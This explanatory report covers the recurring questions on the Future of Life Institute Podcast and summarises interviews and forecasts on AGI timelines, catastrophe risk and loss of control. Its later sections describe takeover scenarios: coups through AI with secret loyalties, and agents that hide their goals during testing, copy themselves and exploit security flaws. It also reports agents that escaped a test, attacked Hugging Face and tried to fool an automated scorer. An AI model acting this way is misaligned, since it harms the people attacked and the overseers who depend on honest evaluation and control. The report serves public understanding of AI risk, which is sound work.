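# The questions Gus Docker keeps asking on the Future of Life Institute Podcast

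## The podcast, its host and the record of what he asks

The Future of Life Institute Podcast is a long-form interview show about technologies that could harm whole societies, above all artificial intelligence. Gus Docker hosts and directs it. Its producer, the Future of Life Institute (FLI), is a nonprofit that makes grants, runs public campaigns and presses governments to regulate AI. By June 2026, the catalogue site Play Podcasts listed 269 episodes dating back to 2015, about 310 hours in total.

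Docker studied philosophy and computer science at the University of Copenhagen. He is also active in Effective Altruism Denmark, according to his staff biography, the Future of Life Institute (FLI)'s *Gus Docker*. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out, by evidence and argument, how to do the most good. Others hosted the show before him. An interviewer named Ariel talked to the guests of FLI's *Existential Hope in 2019 and Beyond*, and listeners whose reviews appear in FLI's *Latest Episodes* thank Lucas Perry for his interviewing. FLI's biographies of Docker don't say when he took over, but he had the job by 26 January 2024, when he appeared on the Foresight Institute's *Existential Hope Podcast* (2024) as the host of FLI's podcast.

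That appearance is also the best source for his own views. According to the Foresight Institute's summary, Docker is excited about the future despite the risk from AI. He compared the gap between today and the far future to the gap between the Stone Age and today, so he doubted that anyone can picture that future well. He hoped for technologies that open up new kinds of conscious experience, and he expected mental health to improve greatly, with people easily managing their own well-being. The Foresight Institute set up the series to collect hopeful scenarios, so the format biased his answers towards hope. The summary includes no date for powerful AI and no estimate of the danger.

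His employer's views are easier to identify. Broadly, FLI wants AI that stays under human control and opposes a race to build systems that replace people. It is best known for the Asilomar AI Principles, an early set of guidelines for AI development, and Future of Life Institute's *About* lists its dealings with the United Nations, the US government and the European Union. The slogan on FLI's home page in December 2026 is "Fighting for a human future", and its current projects include a Pro-Human AI Declaration and an AI Safety Index.

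Docker keeps coming back to six questions.

1. When will powerful AI arrive? Guests answer with a timeline, which is most useful as a probability by a date. They may mean artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most intellectual work about as well as people, or superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best human experts in nearly every field. Guests define AGI differently, and the choice of definition can move the date.
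2. How likely is catastrophe? A person's "p(doom)" is their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction or a comparable permanent loss.
3. How could people lose control? Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct the AI systems that matter. It might happen suddenly. It might also happen through gradual disempowerment, a steady handover of work and decisions to AI without any takeover.
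4. Can alignment keep pace with capabilities? Alignment is the work of making an AI system's goals and behaviour match what its developers or users intend. Some guests rely instead on defence in depth, meaning several imperfect safeguards stacked so that one catches what another misses.
5. Why do companies race? Race dynamics are the pressure on each developer or state to move faster, and spend less on safety, because a rival might get ahead.
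6. What regulation or international agreement could work? Much of this turns on verification, the means by which parties to a deal check that the others are keeping it.

### How often each question comes up

This rough count uses what the Future of Life Institute (FLI) publishes about 22 episodes: the twelve newest on its podcast site in June 2026, and ten that it dated between 23 September and 2 December 2026. Two of the twelve are not Docker's interviews. The conversation with Ryan Kidd, who works at the research training programme MATS, comes from another podcast, *The Cognitive Revolution*, and one of the two cancer episodes is a reading of an essay. That leaves ten interviews from the first half of the year.

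An interview counts towards a question if its title, summary or chapter list raises that question, and it can count towards several. The autumn listings contain only titles and dates, so the right-hand column counts titles alone. A title has room for only one subject, so the numbers in the two columns are not directly comparable.

| Question | Ten interviews, first half of 2026 | Ten titles, autumn 2026 |
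|---|---|---|
| When powerful AI will arrive | 3 (Miotti, Ang, Wildeford) | 0 |
| How likely catastrophe is | 1 (Miotti) | 0 |
| How people could lose control | 4 (Miotti, Ang, Prunkl, Aguirre) | 3 (Manson, Tegmark, Aguirre) |
| Whether alignment can keep pace | 3 (Ang, Prunkl, Aguirre) | 0 |
| Why companies race | 2 (Miotti, Aguirre) | 2 (Cozens, Lovely) |
| What rules or agreements could work | 6 (Miotti, Wildeford, Bullock, Aguirre, Toscano, Boine) | 1 (Fihn) |
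| None of the six | 2 (Stein, Javorsky) | 4 (Clarkson, Turkle, Chita-Tegmark, Leahy) |

Some of these episodes could be classified differently. Carina Prunkl, a researcher at the French institute Inria, talked mainly about tests that fail to keep up with AI systems, which is close to the alignment question but not the same. The title of Connor Leahy's episode mentions an incident with swarms of AI agents, and the episode probably belongs under loss of control.

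In the chapters listed in the Future of Life Institute's podcast feed, rules and agreements come up most often, and the likelihood of catastrophe least. Only the interview with Andrea Miotti, who founded the campaign group Control AI and wants a global ban on superintelligence, has a chapter on extinction risk. The count reflects which subjects are discussed at length. Docker may well ask for probabilities in passing, but a two-minute exchange rarely gets its own chapter.

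About a third of the 20 episodes in the table are mostly about something else. Emilia Javorsky, a physician, argued that biology's complexity and poor data hold back cancer cures more than a lack of intelligence does. Zak Stein discussed how human-like AI exploits people's need for attachment, and Claire Boine discussed how companion apps make users dependent. Michael Toscano talked about AI and the family, in an episode with chapters ranging from companion design to Catholic social teaching. The table includes Boine's and Toscano's episodes only because they also discussed rules for such products. In the autumn, the psychologists Sherry Turkle and Meia Chita-Tegmark discussed similar topics, and Michael Patrick Clarkson talked about a film on social erasure by AI.

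### What belongs to Docker and what does not

The record is weak on attribution. The Future of Life Institute's site puts Docker's name on old episodes that other people hosted. His author page there runs to 23 screens of about a dozen episodes each, roughly the entire catalogue, and includes conversations with Stuart Russell and Jaan Tallinn from years earlier. The podcast feed even credits him as the author of the cancer essay. The feed's owner name is still the template text "Your Name", so its labels are weak evidence.

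The Future of Life Institute did not name the interviewer for the ten autumn episodes, including *The Trillion-Dollar AI Race to Replace Us (with Garrison Lovely)* and *Give AI Rights, Lose Control Forever*. Docker probably conducted the interviews, since he is the show's regular host, but it is safer to treat the titles as the podcast's subjects and leave particular questions unattributed. There is better confirmation for some earlier episodes. *The Cognitive Revolution* re-ran Docker's interview with the researcher Tom Davidson and introduced Docker by name, according to the transcript *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence* (2025), posted by the GitHub user allenday.

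Chapter titles are good evidence of what Docker and his guests discussed, but weak evidence of how he phrased his questions. The 2026 show notes credit an outside production firm, aipodcast.ing, whose staff or software may have written headings such as "Race dynamics and public". Transcripts are a better source for his wording, but the available ones are often automatic. The transcript of his 2025 interview with Ben Goertzel labels every turn "Speaker", runs one of Docker's interjections into Goertzel's reply, and gives the name of Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as both "Sam Otlus" and "Sam Albin". This report therefore uses context to identify Docker as the speaker in the quotations below. For example, the person asking Goertzel about Goertzel's childhood is Docker.

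FLI employs Docker, and at least five of the 22 episodes feature FLI's own people: Anthony Aguirre twice, Max Tegmark once, and Javorsky in both the interview and the essay. No summary from the first half of 2026 describes a guest as an employee of a company that trains leading AI models. FLI's campaigning could explain this, either because it affects who is invited or because company staff turn down invitations from a critic. Either way, agreement among Docker's guests is weak evidence of agreement among experts. The show does include some disagreement, though. Goertzel, who has spent decades trying to build AGI, told Docker on the show that a safety plan co-written by Tegmark, a co-founder of FLI, would not work any time soon.

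### One interview from start to finish

That conversation, the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)* (2025), came out on 23 May 2025. Goertzel runs SingularityNET, a decentralised AI project, and helped popularise the term AGI in the early 2000s. Docker speaks about sixteen times in an hour and a half. He asks short, open questions and lets Goertzel answer for several minutes. When he disagrees, he offers a mild counter-proposal and then usually moves on. The plan of an interview varies with the guest. The Goertzel interview starts with Goertzel's own history, while the show notes for the Future of Life Institute's *Why AIs Misbehave and How We Could Lose Control (with Jeffrey Ladish)* begin with the pace of progress and mention a new experiment in which AI models cheated at chess.

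Docker first asked what had convinced Goertzel that AGI could come in his lifetime. Goertzel credited a library book, *The Prometheus Project* by the physicist Gerald Feinberg, which he found in about 1973 as a small boy in New Jersey. Feinberg argued that machines smarter than people, molecular manufacturing and an end to ageing were a few decades away. Goertzel added that the idea already seemed sensible given the computers of the day. "That doesn't seem obvious to me, given how primitive computers were," Docker replied. Goertzel cited the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 paper on an intelligence explosion, early computer algebra, and a machine victory over the world checkers champion in the late 1960s. The checkers example is wrong, since no program took that title until the 1990s, but Docker didn't challenge it. In response to Docker's objection, Goertzel did concede that it "wasn't obvious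 like it is now" and that the late 1960s were full of over-optimism about AI.

Goertzel said the present boom differs from earlier ones mostly in scale. When he taught neural networks in Australia in the mid-1990s, training one with 35 neurons took about three hours on a fast workstation, so nobody could refine ideas that were basically sound. He also saw AI speeding up AI research, and said he could now do five days' technical work in one. The subject had become respectable too; in the early 2000s, researchers discussed human-level machines in the bar after the conference. Docker thought we had "shot ourselves in the foot" by keeping AGI undiscussable for so long. Goertzel doubted that earlier debate would have helped much, given how badly governments handle hunger and disarmament.

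They then argued about what the first AGI would look like. Docker expected "something very simple that you can scale". Goertzel expected a patchwork of older methods, such as logical reasoning and algorithms modelled on evolution, with a large language model as one part and something more flexible at the centre. He said that first versions of inventions, like first proofs in mathematics, are usually messy, and that much of the complexity of AI systems exists to get round the limits of current hardware. Goertzel reserves "AGI" for a system that can generalise well beyond its experience, as people can. He thought language models with minor additions could do perhaps 95% of human jobs, a figure he described as hand-waving, and still not meet that definition.

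Docker asked whether the notion of aligning AI with human values makes sense at all. Goertzel replied that human values are inconsistent. He gives money to poor people he meets in Africa, then goes home to Seattle and buys musical equipment with money that could have fed more of them, and he thinks humanity as a whole is far more inconsistent than any one person. Docker suggested aiming lower, for "some minimal set of commitments": AI should not cause human extinction, and should not be in complete control of humanity. Goertzel objected that nobody can define these commitments precisely, not that people would reject them. For example, it is unclear whether replacing human cells with engineered ones, or using brain implants, would count as ending humanity. In Jack Williamson's novel *The Humanoids*, robots ordered to guard people from harm end up confiscating hammers and drugging the heartbroken.

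These examples are all edge cases, and a machine that kills everyone would break Docker's commitment on any reading. But Goertzel's argument does weaken the hope that a written rule will hold in cases nobody imagined when writing it. He concluded that principles help only on top of values that a system has absorbed through shared activity, much as with children. He would let an AGI revise its goals slowly and keep its values loosely coupled to human values as both change, though he expected no guarantees. The obvious next question is whether a system free to revise its goals would keep even the minimal commitments, but Docker moved on to benchmarks and the economy.

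There Goertzel blamed slow adoption on institutions more than on technology. He said friends of his had automated a McDonald's drive-through, but the company withdrew the system for organisational reasons. Docker pointed out that market pressure would not allow such delays forever. Goertzel agreed, and predicted human-level AGI around 2029, possibly a few years either side, with superintelligence one to three years later. The futurist Ray Kurzweil published the same 2029 date in 2005.

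Docker asked whether the physical world would prolong that last step, since chips need materials and factories. Goertzel answered, "No, no." He expected an AGI to gain enormously just by rewriting the inefficient software it runs on. He thought the AGI's own caution about altering itself was the most likely thing to slow it down. A race would weaken that caution. If American and Chinese systems reach human level at about the same time, each side will be reluctant to go slowly while it suspects the other of going fast, and the systems themselves might be reluctant too.

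In the transcript of the Future of Life Institute's *Facing Superintelligence (with Ben Goertzel)*, Docker's last question was "what do we do about all of this?" Goertzel's preferred route starts with an open, decentralised first AGI that no company or state controls. He praises the idea, from Tegmark and the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, of rebuilding the world's computing so that its security is mathematically provable. But protecting a language model against a single type of attack roughly doubles its running cost, and computing on encrypted data, which would keep intruders from seeing what an AI is doing, is several hundred times slower. Nobody will accept that during a race, so he would leave the job to the first AGI, which might greatly reduce the expense and the slowdown. This only works if that AGI has good values, and Goertzel hopes his own system, OpenCog Hyperon, will have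 them. Docker did not press him on that. Goertzel finished by saying that he is optimistic in his heart but that, analytically, he sees a very wide range of outcomes, and Docker did not ask him to put a number on his optimism.

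## When powerful AI will arrive and how likely catastrophe is

Docker is mainly interested in why a guest expects powerful AI, what could delay it, and what people should do if it comes early. He rarely asks for a date alone. Goertzel's 2029 forecast, for example, came up while the two were discussing how long companies can put off automation. The Future of Life Institute's summary of an August 2025 interview with Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI forecasts and careers, mentions timelines through 2030, limits on computing and electric power, where progress might stall, and how listeners could prepare.

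In September 2025 Docker and the economist Basil Halperin discussed whether financial markets offer evidence about when powerful AI will arrive. People who expect to be far richer in ten years, or dead, have less reason to save today. If enough investors expected either, they would save less and borrow more, and long-term interest rates would rise. Low rates are some evidence that markets don't expect AI to transform the economy soon. The Future of Life Institute's chapter list for the interview includes secrecy at AI companies, which could weaken this evidence because prices can only reflect what traders know.

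Docker asks even less directly about the likelihood of catastrophe. He did not ask Goertzel for a probability. He also did not ask for one in the first hour of his interview with Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who had already published a well-known estimate. None of the 19 chapter titles in the Future of Life Institute's listing for the Carlsmith interview is about the size of the risk. Two conversations are a small sample, but they are consistent with the 2026 chapter count, in which extinction risk hardly appears. Docker seems to prefer asking what would change a guest's mind.

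### Peter Wildeford on bubbles and adoption

The Future of Life Institute released the episode *Why AI Is Not a Normal Technology* on 29 April 2026, with guest Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network and a highly ranked forecaster. He and Docker spent about eleven minutes on forecasting methods and another eleven on AGI timelines and policy. The published summary includes Wildeford's main position, that AI is neither a bubble nor a normal technology, but no date for AGI.

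The phrase "normal technology" comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. On that view, AI may change the world as much as electricity or the internet did, but it remains a tool that people can control without drastic new policies. Wildeford discusses benchmark trends and adoption lags, which both bear on this view. Benchmarks are standard tests that help estimate when AI will be able to do a job. The adoption lag is the further wait until employers use it for that job. If the lag is long, even a very capable system can look normal in economic statistics for years, so a lack of visible economic change doesn't settle whether the view is right.

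In *AI is probably not a bubble*, Wildeford wrote in autumn 2025 that OpenAI's annualised revenue (the latest month's revenue times twelve) had risen from $200 million in March 2023 to $13 billion in August 2025. But the company expected to lose $14 billion in 2025 and $45 billion in 2028, and it planned to increase its revenue from about $10 billion to $100 billion in three years, which no US company had done in under seven.

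He thought the dot-com crash was a poor comparison, because many of those companies lost money on every sale, whereas AI companies lose money mostly on construction. British railways in the 1840s were a closer match. Parliament authorised more than 8,000 miles of new line in three years, the crash of 1847 ruined thousands of investors, and the railways went on to support the country's industry. One difference is that AI data centres fill up as soon as they open, with chips and electricity in short supply but plenty of customers.

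Wildeford gave a roughly 30% chance of an AI-driven fall of more than 20% in AI-heavy stocks within three years. His most likely outcome, at about 55%, was that OpenAI would renegotiate some deals and raise money on worse terms while AI kept improving. He also wrote that he didn't know whether AI was a bubble, which is more cautious than the essay's title or the podcast's summary. A crash would be weak evidence about when AGI will arrive, because investors can be right about a technology and still lose money, as many did with railways.

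He thought AI differed from a railway because more investment might eventually produce a system able to automate the whole economy. He imagined a railway company that, after laying some unknown amount of track, could sell a cure for cancer and compete with nearly every other business. He thought such an outcome was plausible for AI if current trends continued. His main example was the progress on software tasks measured by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems.

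A reader objected in the comments that those tasks cover a narrow part of the economy, and that METR's headline measure requires success only half the time. Getting from 50% to 99% reliability could be a very different problem from reaching 50%. These are good reasons not to read an automation date off the chart. The reliability objection is weaker for work that a computer can check easily, since an AI can fail several times and submit the attempt that passes.

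### From a trend line to a date

METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a human expert needs to do it. A model's "time horizon" is the length of task at which it succeeds about half the time. *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, by a forecaster who had joined METR, puts the record in early 2026 at about five hours, held by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5. At the historical pace, the record would have reached a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Within a month of making forecasts for 2026, the forecaster considered the ones about software "much too conservative".

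The date depends heavily on the assumed pace. METR used to estimate that time horizons doubled every seven months, or slightly more than tripled each year. *METR Time Horizons* gives a newer estimate of about tenfold growth a year. To get from five-hour tasks to tasks that take a person a full working year, or about 2,000 hours, time horizons have to grow by a factor of 400. That takes about five years at the older pace and a little over two and a half at the newer one. *METR Time Horizons* predicts that the pace will slow in 2026 or 2027, which would put the date in between.

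Nobody knows whether 2,000 hours is the right target, though. The AI Futures Project's model tries to predict when an "Automated Coder" will arrive, meaning an AI so useful that the leading company would sooner fire its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the forecasters admitted that they could not tell which time horizon this corresponds to, or whether any finite one does, and called this a huge weakness of their original method.

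Results also depend on the kind of task. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts that by the end of 2026, AI will complete half of some software tasks that take people years or even decades. This covers only tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas. The author's estimate for full automation of AI research and development by the end of 2028 rose from about 15% to a bit below 30%, a much smaller change than the software forecast alone might suggest. The author warned that the estimates might change with further thought.

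### Joe Carlsmith on changing one's mind early

Docker's interview with Carlsmith is from 2023, judging by how they discuss GPT-4 as current and the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot as recent. Its description of the state of AI is out of date, but the reasoning holds up better. Carlsmith was then an analyst at Open Philanthropy, a foundation that makes grants in several fields, and had just written an essay about a habit he had noticed in himself and others.

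In the Future of Life Institute's *Joe Carlsmith on How We Change Our Minds About AI Risk*, Carlsmith described how people become more worried about AI after trying a new model. That is reasonable if the model surprised them, but Carlsmith had expected much of this progress. He and a colleague had built a model of AI timelines that included a "wake up", when the wider world suddenly starts taking AI seriously. The reaction to ChatGPT looked a lot like that, and he still became more worried. If he could see the evidence coming, he should have been that worried before it arrived.

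In Bayesian reasoning, the standard mathematical account of how to revise beliefs, today's probability should equal the average of the probabilities a person might hold later, weighted by how likely each one is. If today's probability is *p* and there is a chance *r* that it later reaches some higher figure *q*, those cases contribute at least *r* × *q* to the average, so *r* can be at most *p*/*q*. Someone who puts AI risk at 1% should therefore give at most a one-in-ten chance to ever raising that estimate to 10%.

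Carlsmith applied this to an imagined GPT-7 that could solve the Millennium Prize problems, which are famous open questions in mathematics. Suppose a sceptic thinks there is a one in 1,000 chance of seeing that, and would put AI risk at 1% if it happened. The sceptic's estimate today must then be at least one in 100,000. That is tiny, but it means the sceptic can't dismiss the risk completely, and less extreme assumptions raise the minimum quickly.

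The rule fixes the average of a person's possible future estimates, but a move in one direction can still be more likely than a move in the other. Someone at 10% might expect an 80% chance of moving up to 12% and a 20% chance of moving down to 2%, which still averages 10%. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (April 2026) overstates the rule when it claims that good Bayesians shouldn't be able to predict which way they will move, but its record of published forecasts is still useful. Most forecasters moved their AGI dates earlier between 2023 and 2025. Many, including Wildeford, then moved them later, and everyone who updated between January and April 2026 moved them earlier again. These reversals suggest that the next change was harder to predict than it felt.

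Carlsmith also discussed how far to trust a gut feeling that an argument is unreal. He used to trust it quite a lot, reasoning that instincts evolved to notice real tigers, while abstract discussion is often about showing which group one belongs to. When predictions from his abstract models of AI began to come true, he gave the models more weight. He still didn't want to ignore gut feelings completely, because they hold information that a model leaves out, and people who suppress them may struggle to act on what they believe. He advised writing down a rough model, even if it takes only a day, because someone who has made a prediction can find out what was wrong with it.

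Docker asked why better AI should count as evidence of danger, and suggested that a long run of powerful models without accidents might be reassuring. Carlsmith disagreed, saying that the worry had always been about systems above some threshold of ability and that nobody had claimed the models of 2023 would destroy the world. Other things equal, he said, a more capable system can do more harm. He accepted that progress in understanding and controlling AI could outweigh this, but he didn't see enough of it.

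Docker pointed out that if disaster comes suddenly above a threshold, with no earlier series of smaller disasters, it becomes "perhaps difficult to debunk the idea of AI risk". Carlsmith agreed that in some scenarios no observation could distinguish the good future from the bad one until the last moment. But he thought such cases unlikely, because it would be odd for no evidence to appear beforehand. More typically, he thought, people would see AI systems behaving badly, fail to understand them, and press on because of competition.

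He also pointed out that the hopeful stories contain predictions. Researchers might make good progress on alignment, companies might refuse to release dangerous systems, or the whole field might slow down. Someone whose optimism rests on one of these should become more worried if it keeps failing to happen. AI risk is therefore partly falsifiable, since evidence can raise or lower its probability, but a lack of accidents so far doesn't refute it.

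Docker then said his own probabilities were "jumping around" depending on the framing. AI takeover seemed very unlikely if he thought of it as one science-fiction scenario among many, but very likely if he asked when a species had last stayed in control alongside a more intelligent one. Carlsmith found both framings compelling. He recalled that predictions of catastrophe from population growth had rested on a simple, persuasive argument and had been badly wrong. He had no formula for combining the two framings.

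### Multiplying stages

Breaking the question into parts is one way to make an estimate less dependent on framing. Carlsmith did this in his 2021 report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, which covers catastrophe by 2070 from AI systems that plan, understand their situation and seek power against human wishes. Each probability after the first is conditional on everything above it having happened.

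| Stage | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| People can build such systems at an affordable cost | 65% | 65% |
| Developers have strong reasons to build and use them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to make than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 21% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do enormous damage | 65% | 14% |
| The problem grows until people lose power for good | 40% | 5.4% |
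| That outcome counts as an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith rounded the result to 5%. In 2022 he added that his estimate had risen above 10%.

Modest changes to the estimates can move the total that much. Raising the third stage from 40% to 80% doubles the total to about 10%. Raising only the first stage to 95%, which looks reasonable after the progress since 2021, gives 7.5%. Adding ten percentage points to each of the first five stages gives 12%. Two people who nearly agree at every stage can reach very different totals, and a total of "5.1%" looks much more precise than it is.

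Some critics distrust the method itself. Almost any event looks improbable if someone divides it into enough steps and gives each a moderate probability, a problem the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky calls the "multiple-stage fallacy". In 2015 the forecaster Nate Silver listed six hurdles between Donald Trump and the Republican nomination, gave him about even odds at each, and arrived at roughly 2%, but Trump won the nomination. The later odds should have been much higher, because a candidate who has cleared four hurdles is stronger than he looked at the start. A list of stages can also omit other routes to the same outcome.

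The reply is that multiplying is correct as long as each probability assumes the earlier stages have happened. I think that is right mathematically, but the probabilities are still hard to estimate, because people struggle to imagine themselves four stages into a strange future. A sensible check is to estimate the total again with fewer stages, or to list what has to go right for people to stay in control, which also involves several stages. The table's main advantage is that someone who rejects Carlsmith's 5% can say which row is wrong.

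### Other forecasts from 2026

*METR Time Horizons* gives one of the shorter forecasts. The current rate of growth in METR's trend suggests a median of about three years until AGI, or around 2029, the same year Goertzel gave. The Redwood Research estimate is a bit below a 30% chance that AI research will be fully automated by the end of 2028.

In Epoch AI's *Disagreements on AGI timelines*, Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett, both formerly of Epoch AI, discuss why people's timelines differ. They treat AI's arrival partly as a question about the economy, and not as the appearance of one all-powerful system.

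Forecasters on the public site Metaculus have a later median date for AGI than the METR trend suggests. In February 2026, they gave on average a 25% chance of AGI by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines*.

| Source | Date of forecast | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goertzel | May 2025 | Human-level AGI | Around 2029 |
| Metaculus | February 2026 | AGI, under a four-part definition | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 |
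| *METR Time Horizons* | 2026 | AGI | Median of about three years |
| Redwood Research | 2026 | Full automation of AI research and development | A bit below 30% by the end of 2028 |

These forecasts are for different events, so some of the spread between the dates may come from the definitions. Goertzel's definition of AGI requires more than the ability to do most jobs, and an AI that can do all AI research might still fail at other work.

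Agreement between forecasters is also weaker evidence than it looks, because many of them watch the same models and benchmarks. When a new result moves all their forecasts in the same direction, the shift is closer to one piece of evidence than to a dozen. The forecasts are more useful as a range to plan for. For example, the Metaculus forecasters' median was 2033, but they still gave a one-in-four chance of AGI by 2029.

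Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive can be checked once their dates pass. By the end of 2028 it should be clear whether AI has fully automated AI research, and a forecaster who publishes many probabilities builds a record that others can check. An estimate of the chance of catastrophe is much harder to score. If no catastrophe happens, people who said 5% and people who said 40% can both say that the more likely outcome occurred. But some of the stages can be checked earlier, such as whether developers can build these systems and whether safe versions prove much harder to make.

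## How people could lose control and whether alignment can keep pace

Docker asks more directly how people could lose control than when it might happen or how likely it is. In an interview that FLI released in July 2025, he first asked Tom Davidson, a senior research fellow at the research organisation Forethought, which features AI systems would need before they could take over a government. Davidson was less concerned about AI rising up by itself than about a few powerful people using it to seize power. He would watch AI's abilities in persuasion, political strategy, hacking, military robotics and, above all, AI research.

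Docker then asked what an AI-enabled military coup would look like "in more concrete terms", and Davidson told a story about a president, a robot army and a crowd of protesters. In allenday's transcript, Docker then says how this differs from past coups, asks about historical precedents, and goes through three kinds of coup with Davidson one at a time. Questions like these make a guest break the fear into steps, so listeners can doubt a particular step without having to accept or reject the whole fear.

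### A few people seize power

Davidson's simplest coup goes roughly like this.

1. AI systems and robots become good enough to replace soldiers and commanders, and rivalry between states pushes armies to adopt them.
2. The head of state insists that the new army be loyal to him personally. He might cite an emergency and fire senior officers who object. Davidson thinks this would violate the principles of the US constitution, but he isn't sure it would be illegal, because nobody has written laws for robot armies.
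3. The head of state orders a coup. Robots surround the White House and put down the protests.
4. People go on strike, but AI can do their jobs too, so the strike has little effect.

In the past, a coup needed a fair number of soldiers to take part and senior officers to stand aside, and Docker pointed out that the plotters also had to maintain those alliances afterwards. Davidson said there is a "phase shift" when AI can fully replace people. As long as AI only helps soldiers and officials do their jobs, they can still refuse to do them.

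In Davidson's second kind of coup, the head of an AI company that has already automated its research could build secret loyalties into later models. The army might then buy robots that appear to follow the law but secretly obey the company. In the third kind, a small group has much more powerful AI than anyone else. None of these coups has to begin with tanks in the street. Davidson's precedents included Venezuela and Hungary, where elected leaders gradually removed checks on their power. He thought this would be easier for a leader who could replace reluctant civil servants with obedient AI.

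The best objection is that too many people would have a reason to stop a small group from taking complete control. Davidson himself points out that no small group has such control today, so everyone else can watch for attempts to gain it and block them. He would also have AI systems obey the law instead of any one leader, and report suspicious activity to several powerful people. The objection is fairly convincing for an openly loyal robot army, which would take time to build and would threaten many officers' careers. It is much less convincing for an AI system with a secret loyalty, because the people who would object wouldn't know about it. In that case, a lot depends on whether outsiders can find out what goals a model has learned.

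### People hand over control a little at a time

Gradual disempowerment can happen without anyone plotting it. The Future of Life Institute's *Defense in Depth* is an April 2026 interview with Li-Lian Ang of BlueDot Impact, which trains people to work on AI safety. It has a chapter of about seven and a half minutes on gradual disempowerment and jobs, and a shorter one on concentrated power. The show notes mention power building up in either companies or AI systems. Ang had earlier discussed BlueDot's three main concerns in Into AI Safety's *Growing BlueDot's Impact*: weaker oversight in dangerous settings such as accelerated warfare, catastrophic terrorism, and the concentration of wealth and power. The Future of Life Institute Podcast had also covered gradual disempowerment in December 2025, in *How Humans Could Lose Power Without an AI Takeover*, with the computer scientist David Duvenaud.

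The argument starts with ordinary competition. A company gives some work to AI because it is cheaper or faster, and its rivals have to follow. Governments and armies do the same. Each decision can be sensible, and every AI system may do what its owner asked. But after enough of these decisions, institutions no longer need many people to work, fight or pay taxes on their wages. People then have less to bargain with, and their interests count for less in later decisions.

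The argument assumes that people have influence mainly because institutions need them. Adam Gleave, who runs the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, accepts part of this. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Full-Stack AI Safety*, he told Nathan Labenz that even a dictatorship currently needs people to run it, and that AI could end that dependence. Docker's show also carried the conversation, as *Can Defense in Depth Work for AI?* (2025), but Labenz asked the questions.

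Gleave still doubts that people would lose all their power this way, because a slow process gives them time to react. His example is recruitment. AI-written applications had flooded FAR.AI's job adverts, so it was having to use AI for the first round of screening. If the screening led to bad hires, though, somebody could sell a better tool, or employers could rely more on personal contacts, run more work trials, or charge applicants a dollar. He also said that AI would be competing with people who use AI, not with unaided people. He compared the likely result to being the third son of a European noble family, with a comfortable life, some influence, and not much say in the main events.

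The recruitment example works because an employer who makes bad hires notices the problem and has money to fix it. A worker who has lost their wages may notice just as clearly but be unable to respond, so the corrections have to come before people lose their bargaining power. The third son also depended on other people respecting his inheritance. Labenz asked how people would keep any property rights once AI drove the economy, and Gleave replied that nothing in the structure of society would guarantee them any more. His comfortable outcome is still possible, but it depends on people making political choices fairly early.

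### Capable agents break away

A sudden loss of control leaves much less time for correction. Davidson said it could start when AI matches the best human AI researchers, and a field with perhaps a thousand top people suddenly has millions of automated ones. AI abilities would then improve within months, while Gleave pointed out that new laws and companies take years. If one system had goals that its developers didn't intend, and hid them during testing, it could copy itself many times and exploit security flaws in the other AI systems that would by then run much of the economy. People might discover its goals only when they could no longer switch it off.

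This story assumes fast progress and, more importantly, an AI that is inclined to act against people and patient enough to wait until it could win. Gleave thought that AI systems in a heavily automated economy could revolt, but in October 2025 he saw little evidence that they were inclined to. He also expected human attackers to exploit any security flaws first. As for patience, he suggested training a copy of a model to be hostile and seeing how much it can get away with. This gives a warning of what the model can do, even if nobody can tell whether the original is honest.

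Labenz put the opposing case to him, which he had heard from the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. On this view, the dangerous attack will be one that nobody planned for, so all the defences will fail together, at about the time AI becomes smart enough to wait until it is confident of winning before it attacks. Gleave's hostile copies are a partial answer, since they could reveal the ability before anyone uses it, but they only help if developers look for the right kind of attack and stop when they find it.

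Preventing a sudden takeover can also conflict with preventing a coup. Putting all advanced AI under one tightly guarded project would leave fewer places for an agent to escape from, but it would give the people in charge the exclusive access that Davidson fears. The Future of Life Institute's *How to Avoid Two AI Catastrophes* (2026), with Nora Ammann of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, covers a similar pair of dangers, described in the title as domination and chaos. Its topics include rogue AI on one side and runaway competition on the other.

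### The Hugging Face incident

Until 2026, discussions of runaway agents relied mostly on thought experiments and small laboratory tests. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed a break-in that it said was "driven, end to end, by an autonomous AI agent system". A few days later, according to *How the OpenAI-Hugging Face Hack May Affect the Geopolitics of AI Governance* (Hendrix, 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that the agents ran on its models. OpenAI had been testing how well the models could hack, and had made them less likely to refuse such work. Brangham and Norris reported for the US broadcaster PBS, in *Artificial intelligence agents going rogue fuel calls for regulation*, that hundreds of agents had broken their restrictions and attacked another company without anyone telling them to. They also reported similar events at Anthropic and Meta.

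There is little doubt that OpenAI's agents left a test environment and broke into a real company, Hugging Face, without being asked to. According to an account by Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted in Platformer, the agents could already work out the answers to the test before the attack. But they believed that an automated scorer would check whether they had found the answers in the intended way, and most of the agents that attacked Hugging Face were looking for information that would help them fool it. The scorer did no such check, so they had no need to fool it.

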